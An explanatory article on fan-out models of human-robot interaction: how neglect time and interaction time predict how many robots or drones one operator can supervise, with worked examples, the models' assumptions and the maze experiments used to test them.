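# Fan-out and neglect tolerance: estimating how many robots one operator can supervise

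## Why one person is asked to supervise several robots, and what supervision means

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person, the operator, can effectively supervise at once. The term comes from research on how people and robots work together. Fan-out models estimate this number from how long a robot can run while the operator ignores it and how long the operator takes to deal with it when it needs attention. Computer scientists developed these models in the early 2000s with search robots in mind. Armed forces are also strongly interested in fan-out because they want to fly more drones than they could staff with one crew per drone.

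### The staffing problem

A single drone can need several people to operate it. In a 2007 review from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues noted that the Predator and the Shadow, two drones then in heavy use, each needed a crew of two. Usually one person flies and navigates while the other handles the cameras and the rest of the payload, according to *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people unless it follows a pre-programmed path.

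Such figures need care because they count different people. The six include those who maintain the drone. In *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest contribution published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Richard Drake gives up to 150 to 200 people for each older drone, counting maintenance, pilot and targeting crews, but he cites no source. He says that the cheap drones Ukraine flies commonly have one operator each, and that this is leaner than most forces manage. Fan-out measures only how many drones the person at the controls can handle, so a force that doubled it would still need as many people per drone to charge batteries and repair airframes.

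Interest in reversing the ratio predates the war in Ukraine. In 2005 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published a roadmap that called for research into the conditions under which one pilot might control several unmanned aircraft at once, and Cummings and colleagues wrote their review in response. Drake argues for the change mostly because of scale. He says training one operator takes three to four weeks, which becomes hard to manage when a force needs to do it for thousands of drones, and each added drone brings another video feed and another set of decisions. He also argues that having fewer operators near the front leaves fewer people exposed to attack and fewer radio signals for an enemy to trace.

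Governments are now funding this work. In January 2026 the US Department of War (the defence department) opened a competition for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carried the department's November announcement that the programme had moved forward. The awards could total $100 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Evaluators look at whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, but the department plans to publish results only after the competition ends. In Britain, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has given the army a test set of eight drones designed to be commanded as a group. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan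 Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* favours the idea but acknowledges that Ukraine lacks battlefield swarming in the strict sense, meaning groups of drones that react to new situations collectively and on their own.

### From flying a drone to supervising it

Under manual control, which engineers call teleoperation when the machine is far away, the operator steers continuously. A person flying a drone with a joystick watches the picture from its camera and keeps correcting the course, and if they look away for long the drone drifts or crashes. Under supervisory control, the operator gives a command now and then, and a computer carries it out and reports back. Cummings and colleagues take their definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, and the important word in it is "intermittently", because one person can supervise several machines only if no single machine needs them all the time.

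Cummings and colleagues draw the three tasks of running a drone as nested loops. The innermost loop is flying, which means keeping the aircraft stable from second to second. The next is navigation, which covers following a route, arriving on time and avoiding threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost is managing the mission and payload, where someone monitors the sensors and decides how to respond to what they detect. A further loop runs alongside these for checking the aircraft's health, and a busy operator gets to it last.

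The nesting shows which tasks depend on which. A drone cannot navigate if it is falling, and it is little use to the mission if it is lost. An operator who has to fly by hand must therefore put flying first, and has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues link many Predator crashes to operators who were overloaded or who got these priorities wrong.

The two-person crew divides the work in the same way, with the pilot handling the inner two loops and the sensor operator the outer one. For one person to supervise several drones, software has to do the pilot's work on every aircraft, and that person has to do the mission work that several sensor operators did before. By 2007 all drones had the technology to fly automatically, and Cummings and colleagues attributed the remaining resistance to culture, since some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the vehicle.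 Mission work was harder to automate because it requires judgement and experience, which they thought automation generally could not supply.

Their comparison of earlier experiments gives a rough idea of how much each loop matters. In every experiment, software handled the basic flying. Operators who had automated help with only navigation or only mission decisions managed at most two drones. They managed four or five when navigation was partly automated and a computer proposed mission decisions for them to approve. In two studies with fully automatic navigation, operators managed eight and twelve vehicles, but these were search munitions and Tomahawk cruise missiles, fast one-way weapons that leave a human little time to do more than set the goal. The upward trend is more trustworthy than any of the numbers, because all the results come from simulators and the reviewers assigned the levels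 of automation afterwards to experiments not designed for this comparison.

### Consent, exception and the loop

How much work the operator still has in the mission loop depends on how much authority the machine has to act. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. If the operator is busy elsewhere and doesn't answer, the action goes ahead only under management by exception.

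Both arrangements sit in the middle of a scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. A little higher, it lists the options or narrows them down. Above management by exception, it decides and acts without human input.

Discussions of armed drones often use another pair of terms. A human in the loop has to act before the machine can proceed, for example by approving each strike. A human on the loop watches a machine that proceeds by itself, and can step in to stop it. Management by consent puts the operator in the loop, and management by exception puts the operator on it. The decision has to be named for either term to mean much, because the same operator may be in the loop for releasing a weapon, on the loop for a change of route, and not involved at all in keeping the aircraft level.

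During the Iraq war, the US Army ran its Patriot air-defence missiles under management by exception, giving operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The missiles brought down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. (Cummings and colleagues date this to 2004, but the Army report they cite is from 2003.) Confusing, often incorrect displays and a lack of operator training were also at fault.

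Management by consent reduces fan-out because the operator must answer every proposal, and each added drone brings more of them. Cummings and colleagues review experiments with mixed results on whether consent or exception works better. Ruff and colleagues found that people controlling up to four drones performed best, and had the best situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next), under consent. Cummings and Mitchell found that management by exception could improve performance when operators had to schedule and carry out high-level tasks for several drones. These findings may be compatible, since in other experiments performance under consent could fall sharply as workload rose.

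### Detection, alert, decision

Much of the mission work on a reconnaissance or attack drone is searching. Traditionally, the drone sends live video and a person watches it. Most of the video may show nothing of interest, but the person cannot know in advance which seconds will matter, so each drone needs someone watching for as long as it searches. An autopilot reduces the pilot's work but leaves the sensor operator as busy as before.

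With onboard detection, software on the drone searches its camera images for targets as it flies its search pattern. When something looks enough like a target, the drone alerts the operator, who judges the image and then orders a strike, asks for another look or tells the drone to keep searching. The next alert may come from a different drone. In principle, a drone needs nothing from the operator between alerts.

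Drake describes one-to-many control in much the same way. Software merges the feeds, ranks the alerts and flags the moments that need a person, and the operator authorises engagements. Systems in the field may not yet do all of this. The Straits Times describes a Ukrainian system, Pasika, whose drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there until ordered to strike targets the operator has identified. With software from the American company Auterion, the operator selects a target and the drones do the rest. But the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law still counts target detection and identification among its next challenges. In these examples, automation has reached the steps after the operator's decision sooner than the search before it.

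Where the full chain does work, the operator's load depends on how many alerts arrive and how long each one takes to judge. Longer flights add to the load only if they produce more alerts. False alarms therefore take up the operator's attention. When the software misses a vehicle, no alert appears and the operator has no sign that anything went wrong. Someone watching live video can miss the vehicle too, but at least has the picture to look at. In experiments by Dixon and colleagues, summarised in the 2007 review, audible alerts improved performance on the tasks they related to and did not affect the others.

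### Where the fan-out models came from

The models grew out of work on ground robots at Brigham Young University. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) described two mobile robots that one person could command from a laptop. They reasoned that an operator who turns from robot A to robot B delays commands to robot A, much as distance delays signals to a machine on the Moon, though the operator's delay is voluntary. Engineers already had ways to control machines despite signal delays, and the same remedy should help here, which is to give the robot enough autonomy to get by until the next command.

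From this they sketched a curve of a robot's effectiveness against the neglect it receives. For a teleoperated robot, the curve starts high and drops almost at once. For a fully autonomous robot, it stays flat but low, because the robot can do fewer of the things its operator wants. Their own robot, in that mode, could only wander about and map its surroundings. Useful designs lie somewhere between these two. The laptop also displayed a simple queue of robots that needed servicing, an early form of an alert list.

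Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted "effective servants" and proposed to judge robots by how much human attention they saved. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), took search and rescue as their task and ran experiments with simulated robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), developed a way to use experiments with a single robot to estimate how many robots one person could manage.

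Jacob Crandall then took a research post at MIT, where the work became connected to military interest in drones. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had people direct simulated robots through a maze. A warning appeared beside a robot's button when it needed input, and no warning meant the robot was making satisfactory progress. Related MIT studies applied the approach to simulated armed drones on missions against air defences.

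These researchers wanted to know how many robots one operator can supervise before performance falls below an acceptable level. *Teams* reports the view that this question is badly posed when the robots mainly gather information, and the suggestion to ask instead how many people it takes to run a given number of robots efficiently. The objection has some force for drones, because someone has to interpret the camera footage, and that person may not be the one giving the commands.

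An operator can attend to other robots while one runs unattended. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, therefore depends on how many spells of attention fit into the time each robot can be left alone. Olsen and Wood illustrate this with a car and a factory robot. A car needs its driver almost all the time it is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for days or months, so one person can look after many of them.

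## The fan-out equation and how it is derived

To calculate how many operator interactions fit into the time a robot is left alone, a designer has to know the longest it can be left. Fan-out models derive this limit from two curves, one showing the robot's performance while the operator ignores it and the other showing its performance after the operator returns.

### How performance falls and recovers

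Performance here means the work a robot is doing at a given moment, as a share of the most it could do. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich calculate this for a robot driving through a maze by dividing the speed at which it is nearing its goal by the speed it would manage on the best route at full power. A perfect robot scores 1, a stationary one scores 0, and one driving away from its goal scores below zero. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a high score can mislead, because a robot that is approaching its goal quickly may be heading into a dead end.

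They explain the falling curve, or neglect curve, with a simple robot that accepts a compass direction, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. On any single leg of its trip, its performance stays level and then drops straight to zero. Because the distance to the next obstacle varies, averaging over many legs turns the sudden drop into a slope. The curve shows this average, or expected, performance. If it stands at 40% after 30 seconds, the robot is still driving at full speed on about four legs in ten and has stopped on the other six.

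*Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) describes experiments that show, for example, how the near-vertical drop for a teleoperated robot can occur. The performance of a joystick-driven robot fell to zero after about half a second of neglect because people let go of the joystick to use the mouse.

The recovery curve starts when the operator turns back to the robot. Performance does not rise at once, because the operator first has to work out where the robot is and what has gone wrong, and it may keep falling during this switching delay. It climbs after the operator decides what to do and gives the command. How soon this happens depends on the interface and on how long the robot has been alone. Crandall and Goodrich imagine a bad interface that describes the obstacles around the robot in text, so the operator has to read and picture the scene before planning a way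 out.

Difficult surroundings can worsen both curves. The simple robot's neglect curve depends on the density of obstacles rather than their total number, so a large forest gives the same curve as a small wood if the trees are equally far apart. Crandall and Goodrich also count junctions, since a robot may need a decision at each one. A neglect time therefore describes a robot doing a particular task in a particular kind of place, and a figure measured in open fields may be badly wrong in a town.

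### From a threshold to two times

Neither curve gives a neglect time until someone chooses the lowest performance they will accept. For example, if a hypothetical robot starts at 100% and loses one percentage point for every second of neglect, it reaches a threshold of 35% after 65 seconds. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to regain awareness of the robot's situation, then 10 seconds to decide on a command, give it and bring the robot back to 100%. The operator has to return after 60 seconds so that performance starts rising just as it reaches the threshold. The neglect time (NT) is therefore 60 seconds and the interaction time (IT) is 15 seconds.

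The 5 seconds of switching have to count as interaction time, because the operator cannot spend them on another robot. Crandall and colleagues describe neglect time as lasting until attention has returned and performance is climbing again. Read literally, that would make neglect time 65 seconds, leave only 10 for the interaction, and raise the fan-out in this example from 5 to 7.5.

### One plus the ratio

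Olsen and Goodrich call the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up its robot attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

For the invented robot this is 15 / 75, or 20%. If one robot takes a fifth of the operator's time, five such robots take all of it. Fan-out (FO) is the inverse of attention demand:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 + NT/IT

With an NT of 60 seconds and an IT of 15, the formula gives 1 + 4 = 5. The operator deals with robot A from 0 to 15 seconds, then spends 15 seconds each on B, C, D and E. At 75 seconds the operator returns to A, which has been alone for exactly 60 seconds. The ratio NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can serve while A is alone, and the 1 is A itself. With a sixth robot, each robot would be alone for 75 seconds, and all six would drop below the threshold. Fractions round down for the same reason, so with an NT of 50 seconds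 the formula gives 4.33, but the operator can keep only four robots above the threshold.

*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) reaches the same sum with a different aim, which is to keep the operator busy. In its system, one person demonstrates parts of a task to a fleet of robot arms while planning software carries out the rest. To keep that person busy, the fleet needs at least one more arm than the ratio of the person's working rate to the software's, which is equivalent to 1 + NT/IT. Fan-out is therefore both the largest team the operator can keep up with and the smallest that keeps the operator fully occupied.

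No term in the equation is specific to wheeled robots or mazes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that it applied directly to unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles, which were becoming autonomous enough for one person to supervise several.

A stricter threshold lowers fan-out. If the same invented robot has to stay above 65%, it reaches the limit after 35 seconds and the operator has to return after 30. With interaction time still at 15 seconds, fan-out falls from 5 to 3. Interaction time may fall too, since the operator finds the robot in a better state, but it would have to halve to 7.5 seconds to keep fan-out at 5. Switching would take 5 of those seconds, leaving 2.5 to decide and give the command.

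The stricter threshold allows fewer robots, but each one performs better. If performance recovers steadily over the last 10 seconds of each interaction, the average over a full cycle is 67.5% with the lower threshold and 82.5% with the stricter one. Five robots at 67.5% do as much work as 3.4 perfect robots, while three at 82.5% do as much as 2.5. The lower threshold gives the higher total here because a robot that performs badly is only slow. It would be a poor choice if a robot below 65% were likely to crash. For a team of a given size, Crandall and colleagues choose the control methods and thresholds that give the highest total performance among the combinations the operator has time for.

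Too much attention can also make a robot perform worse. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) tested two ways of directing robots. With both, performance peaked at a certain attention demand and got worse if the operator spent more time on the robot.

According to the equation, a designer can raise fan-out by lengthening NT or shortening IT, but a change that lengthens NT can also lengthen IT. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might reason well and run alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator has less free time than before.

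### Teams of unlike robots

If the robots differ, there is no single NT or IT to put into the equation. Crandall and colleagues test such a team by asking, for each robot, whether its neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. In symbols, NT for robot *i* must be at least the sum of IT over every other robot. For identical robots this reduces to the fan-out equation. An invented team of three shows how it works:

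| Robot | NT | IT | Time to serve the other two | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 15 s | 20 s | Yes |
| B | 40 s | 10 s | 25 s | Yes |
| C | 30 s | 10 s | 25 s | Yes |

The team is feasible. If C moves onto cluttered ground and its NT drops to 20 seconds, the team fails the test, because the operator needs 25 seconds to serve A and B.

In their 2003 paper, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich used a looser rule, under which the robots' attention demands must total no more than 1. The team with C on cluttered ground passes, since A and B each take 20% of the operator's time and C takes 33%, a total of 73%. The two rules disagree because the 2005 test fits an operator who serves the robots in strict rotation. An operator who goes to C twice per round, in the order C, A, C, B, never leaves any of the three alone for too long. A team can therefore fail the 2005 test even though a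 more flexible operator could manage it.

The sum can also be below 100% for a team that no operator could manage. If interactions with A take 25 seconds instead of 15, the total is still 83%. But C can last only 20 seconds alone, so it waits too long during every interaction with A unless the operator breaks off partway. Although any team above 100% is too much for one person, a lower total doesn't guarantee that one person can manage the team, because one robot may need long interactions while another can't wait.

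### Counting active robots instead of managed ones

Olsen and Wood published a different form of the equation in 2004:

FO = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives a new command. It differs from neglect time because a robot can be active without being neglected. For example, an operator who doesn't trust a robot to measure distance may watch it to make sure it stops in the right place. The robot is making progress, but the operator is not free to do anything else.

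Some of a robot's activity can therefore fall within interaction time. Olsen and Wood call the share of interaction time in which the robot is also active the overlap, O:

AT = O × IT + NT

Dividing this by IT gives FO = O + NT/IT. This equals the other form, 1 + NT/IT, only when O is 1, meaning the robot works the whole time the operator is dealing with it.

At the other extreme, O is 0 and the robot stands still throughout each interaction. With an NT of 60 seconds and an IT of 15 seconds, AT/IT is 4 and 1 + NT/IT is 5. The operator serves five robots in rotation, so at any moment one is standing still while the operator attends to it and the other four are working. AT/IT is the average number of active robots, while 1 + NT/IT is the total number the operator manages.

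This holds for any overlap O. Each robot is active for O × IT + NT seconds of every IT + NT second cycle. Multiplying that share by the number of robots managed, (IT + NT) / IT, gives (O × IT + NT) / IT, which is AT/IT.

The two forms never differ by more than one robot, as Olsen and Wood's examples of a car and a factory robot illustrate. The car moves while its driver steers, so its overlap is 1, and because it has almost no neglect time, both forms give a fan-out of about 1. The factory robot does nothing during set-up, so its overlap is 0. If it runs for 30 days after a day of set-up (an invented figure), one person can manage 31 robots and have 30 running on average. A difference of one robot is trivial here, but it is large for a robot that stands still for a minute of interaction and then runs alone for a minute. One person can manage two of those, but on average only one is running.

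Designers still use the 2004 form. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used it in *FleetScape* to choose fleet sizes for a study in which one person supervises simulated drones inspecting buildings. From trial runs and planned event rates, they estimated an AT of 263 seconds and an average IT of 24.81 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 10.6. They define AT as the interval between required interactions and compute it from how often events occur. That interval appears to run from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, so it would cover a whole cycle of NT + IT, and 10.6 would be the total number of drones managed. If the 263 seconds were neglect time alone, the total would be one higher, or 11.6.

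### What has to be true for the equation to hold

Both forms of the equation require the robots to be independent, which Crandall and colleagues define as meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. If a robot could take over from a stuck one, the operator might abandon the stuck one instead of spending time on it. If two robots had to push the same box, neglecting either would stop both.

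The equation also holds only if the operator deals with one robot at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes software for commanding swarms, notes that sending one command to several robots spreads the command's interaction time over all of them. If the operator in the earlier example could direct three robots with each command, the same five turns would cover fifteen robots. There also has to be useful work for every robot added. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a third robot is pointless when there are only two targets to reach, however easy it is to supervise.

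The equation assumes steady conditions, so that one cycle of neglect and attention is typical of the rest. If the ground gets more cluttered halfway through a mission, NT shrinks, and an operator who was barely keeping up now has too many robots.

Even in steady conditions, the equation uses average times, which can hide a lot of variation. In Xu and colleagues' estimate, half of the interactions are take-offs that need about 5 seconds each, while replanning a drone's route takes about 51. Hardly any interaction lasts the 25 seconds used in the formula. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots difficult tasks, does a similar calculation for ten robots sharing one operator, using times measured with a single robot. It estimates the operator's utilisation (the fraction of time the operator is busy) at between 8.5% and 30.8%, depending on the task. It also warns that these averages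 don't show the maximum number of alerts that could arrive at once or the longest a robot could wait.

The equation assumes perfect scheduling. The five robots in the example fit only if each one needs the operator just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and the equation has no term for waiting. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a thesis that used mathematics and simulation, found that simulated robots surveyed an area much faster under one scheduling rule than when the operator served them first come, first served. It also found that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out. This seems to conflict with Crandall and colleagues, who call fan-out an upper bound, unless the two works mean different things by a manageable team.

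The last assumption is that IT stays the same as the team grows, which Olsen and Goodrich doubted. They divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. They expected planning to depend very little on the number of robots. But choosing takes longer when there are more robots to look through, and they expected understanding a robot's situation to take more effort as fan-out rises. They thought the effort of understanding was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

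Software can send the operator to the robot that seems to need help most. The operator then spends almost no time choosing, but may take longer to understand the situation because they don't know why the software picked that robot.

A fan-out figure derived from a test with one robot will be too high whenever extra robots make each interaction longer. For example, suppose an interaction takes 10 seconds plus one more second for every robot, and NT is 60 seconds. A test with one robot gives an IT of 11 seconds and predicts a fan-out of 6. With six robots, however, each interaction takes 16 seconds, so serving the other five takes 80 seconds, more than the 60 available. The operator can manage only five robots, with an IT of 15 seconds.

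### Why slower robots raise fan-out

Even when all these conditions hold, a higher fan-out does not necessarily mean a better team. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This increases fan-out without making the robot more capable or getting it to its target sooner.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot can drive 120 metres before it needs help, that it stands still during each interaction, and that IT is 15 seconds. At 2 metres per second, its NT is 60 seconds and fan-out is 5. At 1 metre per second, its NT is 120 seconds and fan-out is 9. The five fast robots cover 600 metres in each 75-second cycle, or 8 metres per second. The nine slow robots cover 1,080 metres in each 135-second cycle, which is also 8 metres per second. Each 15-second interaction allows 120 metres of driving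 at either speed, so the four extra robots don't increase the distance the team covers per second. If the robots keep moving during interactions, the slow team does slightly worse, covering 9 metres per second against the fast team's 10.

Slowing down can be worthwhile when the work benefits from it. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot whose job is to study rocks and trees along the way.

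## How the times are measured, and how the equation was tested

The fan-out equation uses interaction time and neglect time, which are both hard to measure. The operator spends most of the interaction time thinking, and neglect time depends on how much the operator trusts the robot. The researchers who proposed the equation therefore had to measure both times indirectly.

### Why interaction time is hard to observe

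An interaction has four parts, from choosing a robot to giving it a command, but only the command leaves a record, as clicks and drags that an experimenter can log. Olsen and Wood found that with several robots, giving commands was a minor part of interaction time. For the rest, the operator just looks at a screen, and without what Olsen and Goodrich called a "mind probe", nobody can tell whether that person is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Eye tracking helps a little, because people's gaze follows different patterns when they do different things, but the equipment is hard to use in many of the places where robots work.

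Olsen and Wood therefore worked backwards. If fan-out equals activity time divided by interaction time, then dividing activity time by fan-out, both of which they could measure, should give interaction time. They didn't trust either measurement to be exact, so they called the result interaction effort (IE) and treated it as a relative score. It can show that one interface demands more work than another, but they did not claim it gives the length of an interaction in seconds. Olsen and Goodrich had earlier proposed two other ways to compute it, one using neglect time and fan-out and the other using people's performance on a second task. They warned against comparing scores from different methods.

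### Why neglect time came out too high

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The times did not fit the fan-out equation. When they watched videotapes of people using the robots, they saw that operators left a robot alone for much less time than these tests suggested.

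People often saw that a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got stuck. They also didn't trust it to get around small obstacles, so they gave it nearer goals they were sure it could reach. A test without an operator also could not measure how much of the robot's running time a person would spend watching it.

Such habits can lower fan-out as much as a stricter threshold does. If the operator of the hypothetical robot with a 60-second neglect time always returns after 30 seconds, fan-out again falls from five to three, even though the robot is just as capable.

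Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which they recorded while people were using the robots. Activity time ends when the operator gives a new command, so intervening early shortens it. It fitted the equation better and was easier to measure. The drawback, as Olsen and Goodrich noted, is that it reflects the operator's behavior as well as the robot's. If people come to trust the robot more, its measured time gets longer even if its software hasn't changed.

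Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of interventions depends on the operator's expertise in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each recording the robot eventually got stuck, and each person could step in once, at any moment, to redirect it. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some robotics knowledge and the 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. A neglect time measured with novices could therefore be too short for experts, and one measured with experts could be too long for novices.

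The study had few experienced operators, and its analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Its participants also had only one robot to watch, and an operator busy with five others has fewer chances to step in early.

### Three ways to measure how many robots a person can handle

The most direct method is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. Olsen and Wood call this point the fan-out plateau. Finding it takes a lot of testing time, because each team size needs its own set of runs with many people, and they say a realistic task takes 20 minutes to several hours.

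Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) tested teams of four, eight and twelve robots in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*. In the full version of their search task, performance improved between four and eight robots and got worse between eight and twelve, so the best team size could be anywhere from five to eleven. Performance per robot also fell as the team grew. A plateau therefore shows when adding another robot stops helping, which may happen long after each robot's performance has dropped below the equation's threshold.

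Some tasks may have no plateau, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which studied large swarms of simple robots. Olsen and Wood only sketched what a curve with a plateau might look like, then used a less demanding method for their experiments, so the paper is wrong to credit them with finding a plateau at about eight robots.

The easier method uses a single team size. The operator gets far more robots than anyone could use, and the experimenter checks at regular intervals how many are active and takes the average. The surplus robots can distract the operator, so the average is only an estimate of fan-out, but Olsen and Wood thought it was good enough for comparing interfaces. The count includes only active robots, so it can be up to one lower than the number the operator is managing.

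The secondary-task method needs only one robot and gives the operator a second task. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) describes a small trial in which four people drove a real robot around a floor of a university building. They steered with a joystick in the right hand and answered arithmetic problems with a mouse in the left, with five seconds for each problem. The more problems they solved while still driving well, the less attention the robot needed. Olsen and Goodrich report that people solved many more problems and drove slightly better when the robot helped with the steering.

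This method lets a designer estimate fan-out before building a second robot, but it leaves out the work of choosing between robots. An arithmetic score doesn't measure the share of the operator's time, so it can be used to rank two interfaces but not to estimate how many robots either would allow. Direct measurements of time still need to be checked with a full team. For example, the workload estimate in *Reverse to Advance* is based on figures such as 21 seconds of help during 2,472 seconds of running, and there is no ten-robot trial to compare it with.

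### When the task runs out before the operator does

Adding robots and counting active ones can both give too low a figure if there isn't enough useful work for the robots, a problem Olsen and Wood call task saturation. It affected their early tests, in which people searched a maze with robots that all started in the top left corner. The robots got in each other's way, and once the front robots were clear, people concentrated on them and forgot the ones behind. Few robots were active, mostly because the corner was crowded. Olsen and Wood fixed this by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze, which they admitted was less realistic for a search.

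The number of robots in use also depended on how much of the maze people could see. When the screen showed the whole maze, they only had to plan routes to visible targets, which kept few robots busy. Hiding every area that no robot had visited meant that people had to explore the maze, which gave the robots more to do. Olsen and Wood used hidden mazes for their main experiments, but even there the average number of active robots fell as people found targets and less work remained.

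In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found that task saturation also occurred when several operators supervised robots together.

### The maze races

Some of Olsen and Wood's first volunteers took their payment without seriously trying to finish quickly, and the videotapes showed that they could easily have handled more robots. The researchers therefore held races in which eight people sat in a room with identical computers and mazes, and the fastest three in each race won cash prizes. Fan-out became much higher and more consistent.

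Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to get a robot to each of 10 targets. They directed a robot by dragging its goal marker across the maze. There were three types of robot:

- The simple robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
- The bouncing robot deflected off obstacles and kept going as long as it could get closer to its goal, so dead ends trapped it.
- The planning robot could see obstacles within a certain distance and plan a path around them, but larger dead ends still trapped it.

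In the first test, the eight people each ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types. Obstacles covered 35% of the maze. The second test was the same except that obstacles covered 22%. The third used 35% again but with a smaller display, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | IE | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | IE | Fan-out, 35% with scrolling | IE |
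|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.97 | 3.63 |

All three robots had the same interface, so if the equation is right, interaction effort should be the same for all of them. In the first test, effort stayed close to 3 while fan-out more than tripled. With fewer obstacles, the robots ran longer between commands and fan-out rose, to 9.09 for the planning robot. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the robots in either test.

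Scrolling should make the operator's work harder, and interaction effort rose by 46% for the simple robot and by 25 to 26% for the other two. But in the second test, the researchers had accepted effort as constant even though it varied by about 26% between robots. They gave no significance test for the comparison between displays. The increase for all three robots still suggests a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

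The equation also doesn't explain one result of the scrolling test. Effort was significantly higher for the simple robot than for the other two, although the interface was the same. Fan-out for that robot was barely above 1, so people were spending nearly all their time on one robot. Olsen and Wood saw that these people gave command after command with little planning, while people with better robots planned more and gave fewer commands. People seem to interact with robots differently when fan-out is very low.

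They investigated this in a fourth test by varying the speed of the simple and bouncing robots. With the simple robot at its fastest, fan-out fell to 0.89, meaning people could not keep even one robot moving all the time, and effort rose from about 3.1 to 3.67. With the bouncing robot, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, and effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. The researchers attributed this drop in effort to the smaller number of active robots, because an operator with fewer robots has less to monitor and switches context less often. If so, interaction time rises with team size, as Olsen and Goodrich suspected, and the equation overestimates fan-out for large teams.

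The speed test also confirms that a higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work done. Multiplying speed by the average number of active robots gives the total distance covered per unit of time. For the bouncing robots, this was about 80% higher at the top speed than at the lowest, even though fan-out was less than half as high. Olsen and Wood didn't publish finishing times for this test, so it isn't clear whether the extra movement helped find the targets sooner.

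### What a constant interaction effort proves

Olsen and Wood computed interaction effort from activity time and fan-out, and did not measure interaction time independently. Putting the computed effort back into the equation therefore always returns the fan-out they started with. The only evidence for the equation is that effort stayed about the same when the robots changed.

Their definitions show what this constancy means. The average number of active robots is the total time that all robots spent active, divided by the length of the race. That total is the number of commands times the average activity time. It follows that:

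IE = AT / FO = length of race / number of commands

Suppose an operator gives 200 commands in a 600-second race, and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds on average. The robots are active for 3,000 seconds in total, so fan-out is 5. Interaction effort is 15 / 5 = 3, and the operator has given one command every 3 seconds. (The published figures differ slightly from this calculation, probably because they are averages over many races.)

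The first test therefore found that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robot they had. The result could have been different, because people with cleverer robots might have spent longer planning each move or taken a rest. But the time between commands equals interaction time only if the operator is busy throughout. If the robots have too little to do, or the operator stops trying, the idle time counts as interaction effort and a good interface looks worse than it is. The unmotivated volunteers would have distorted the results in this way.

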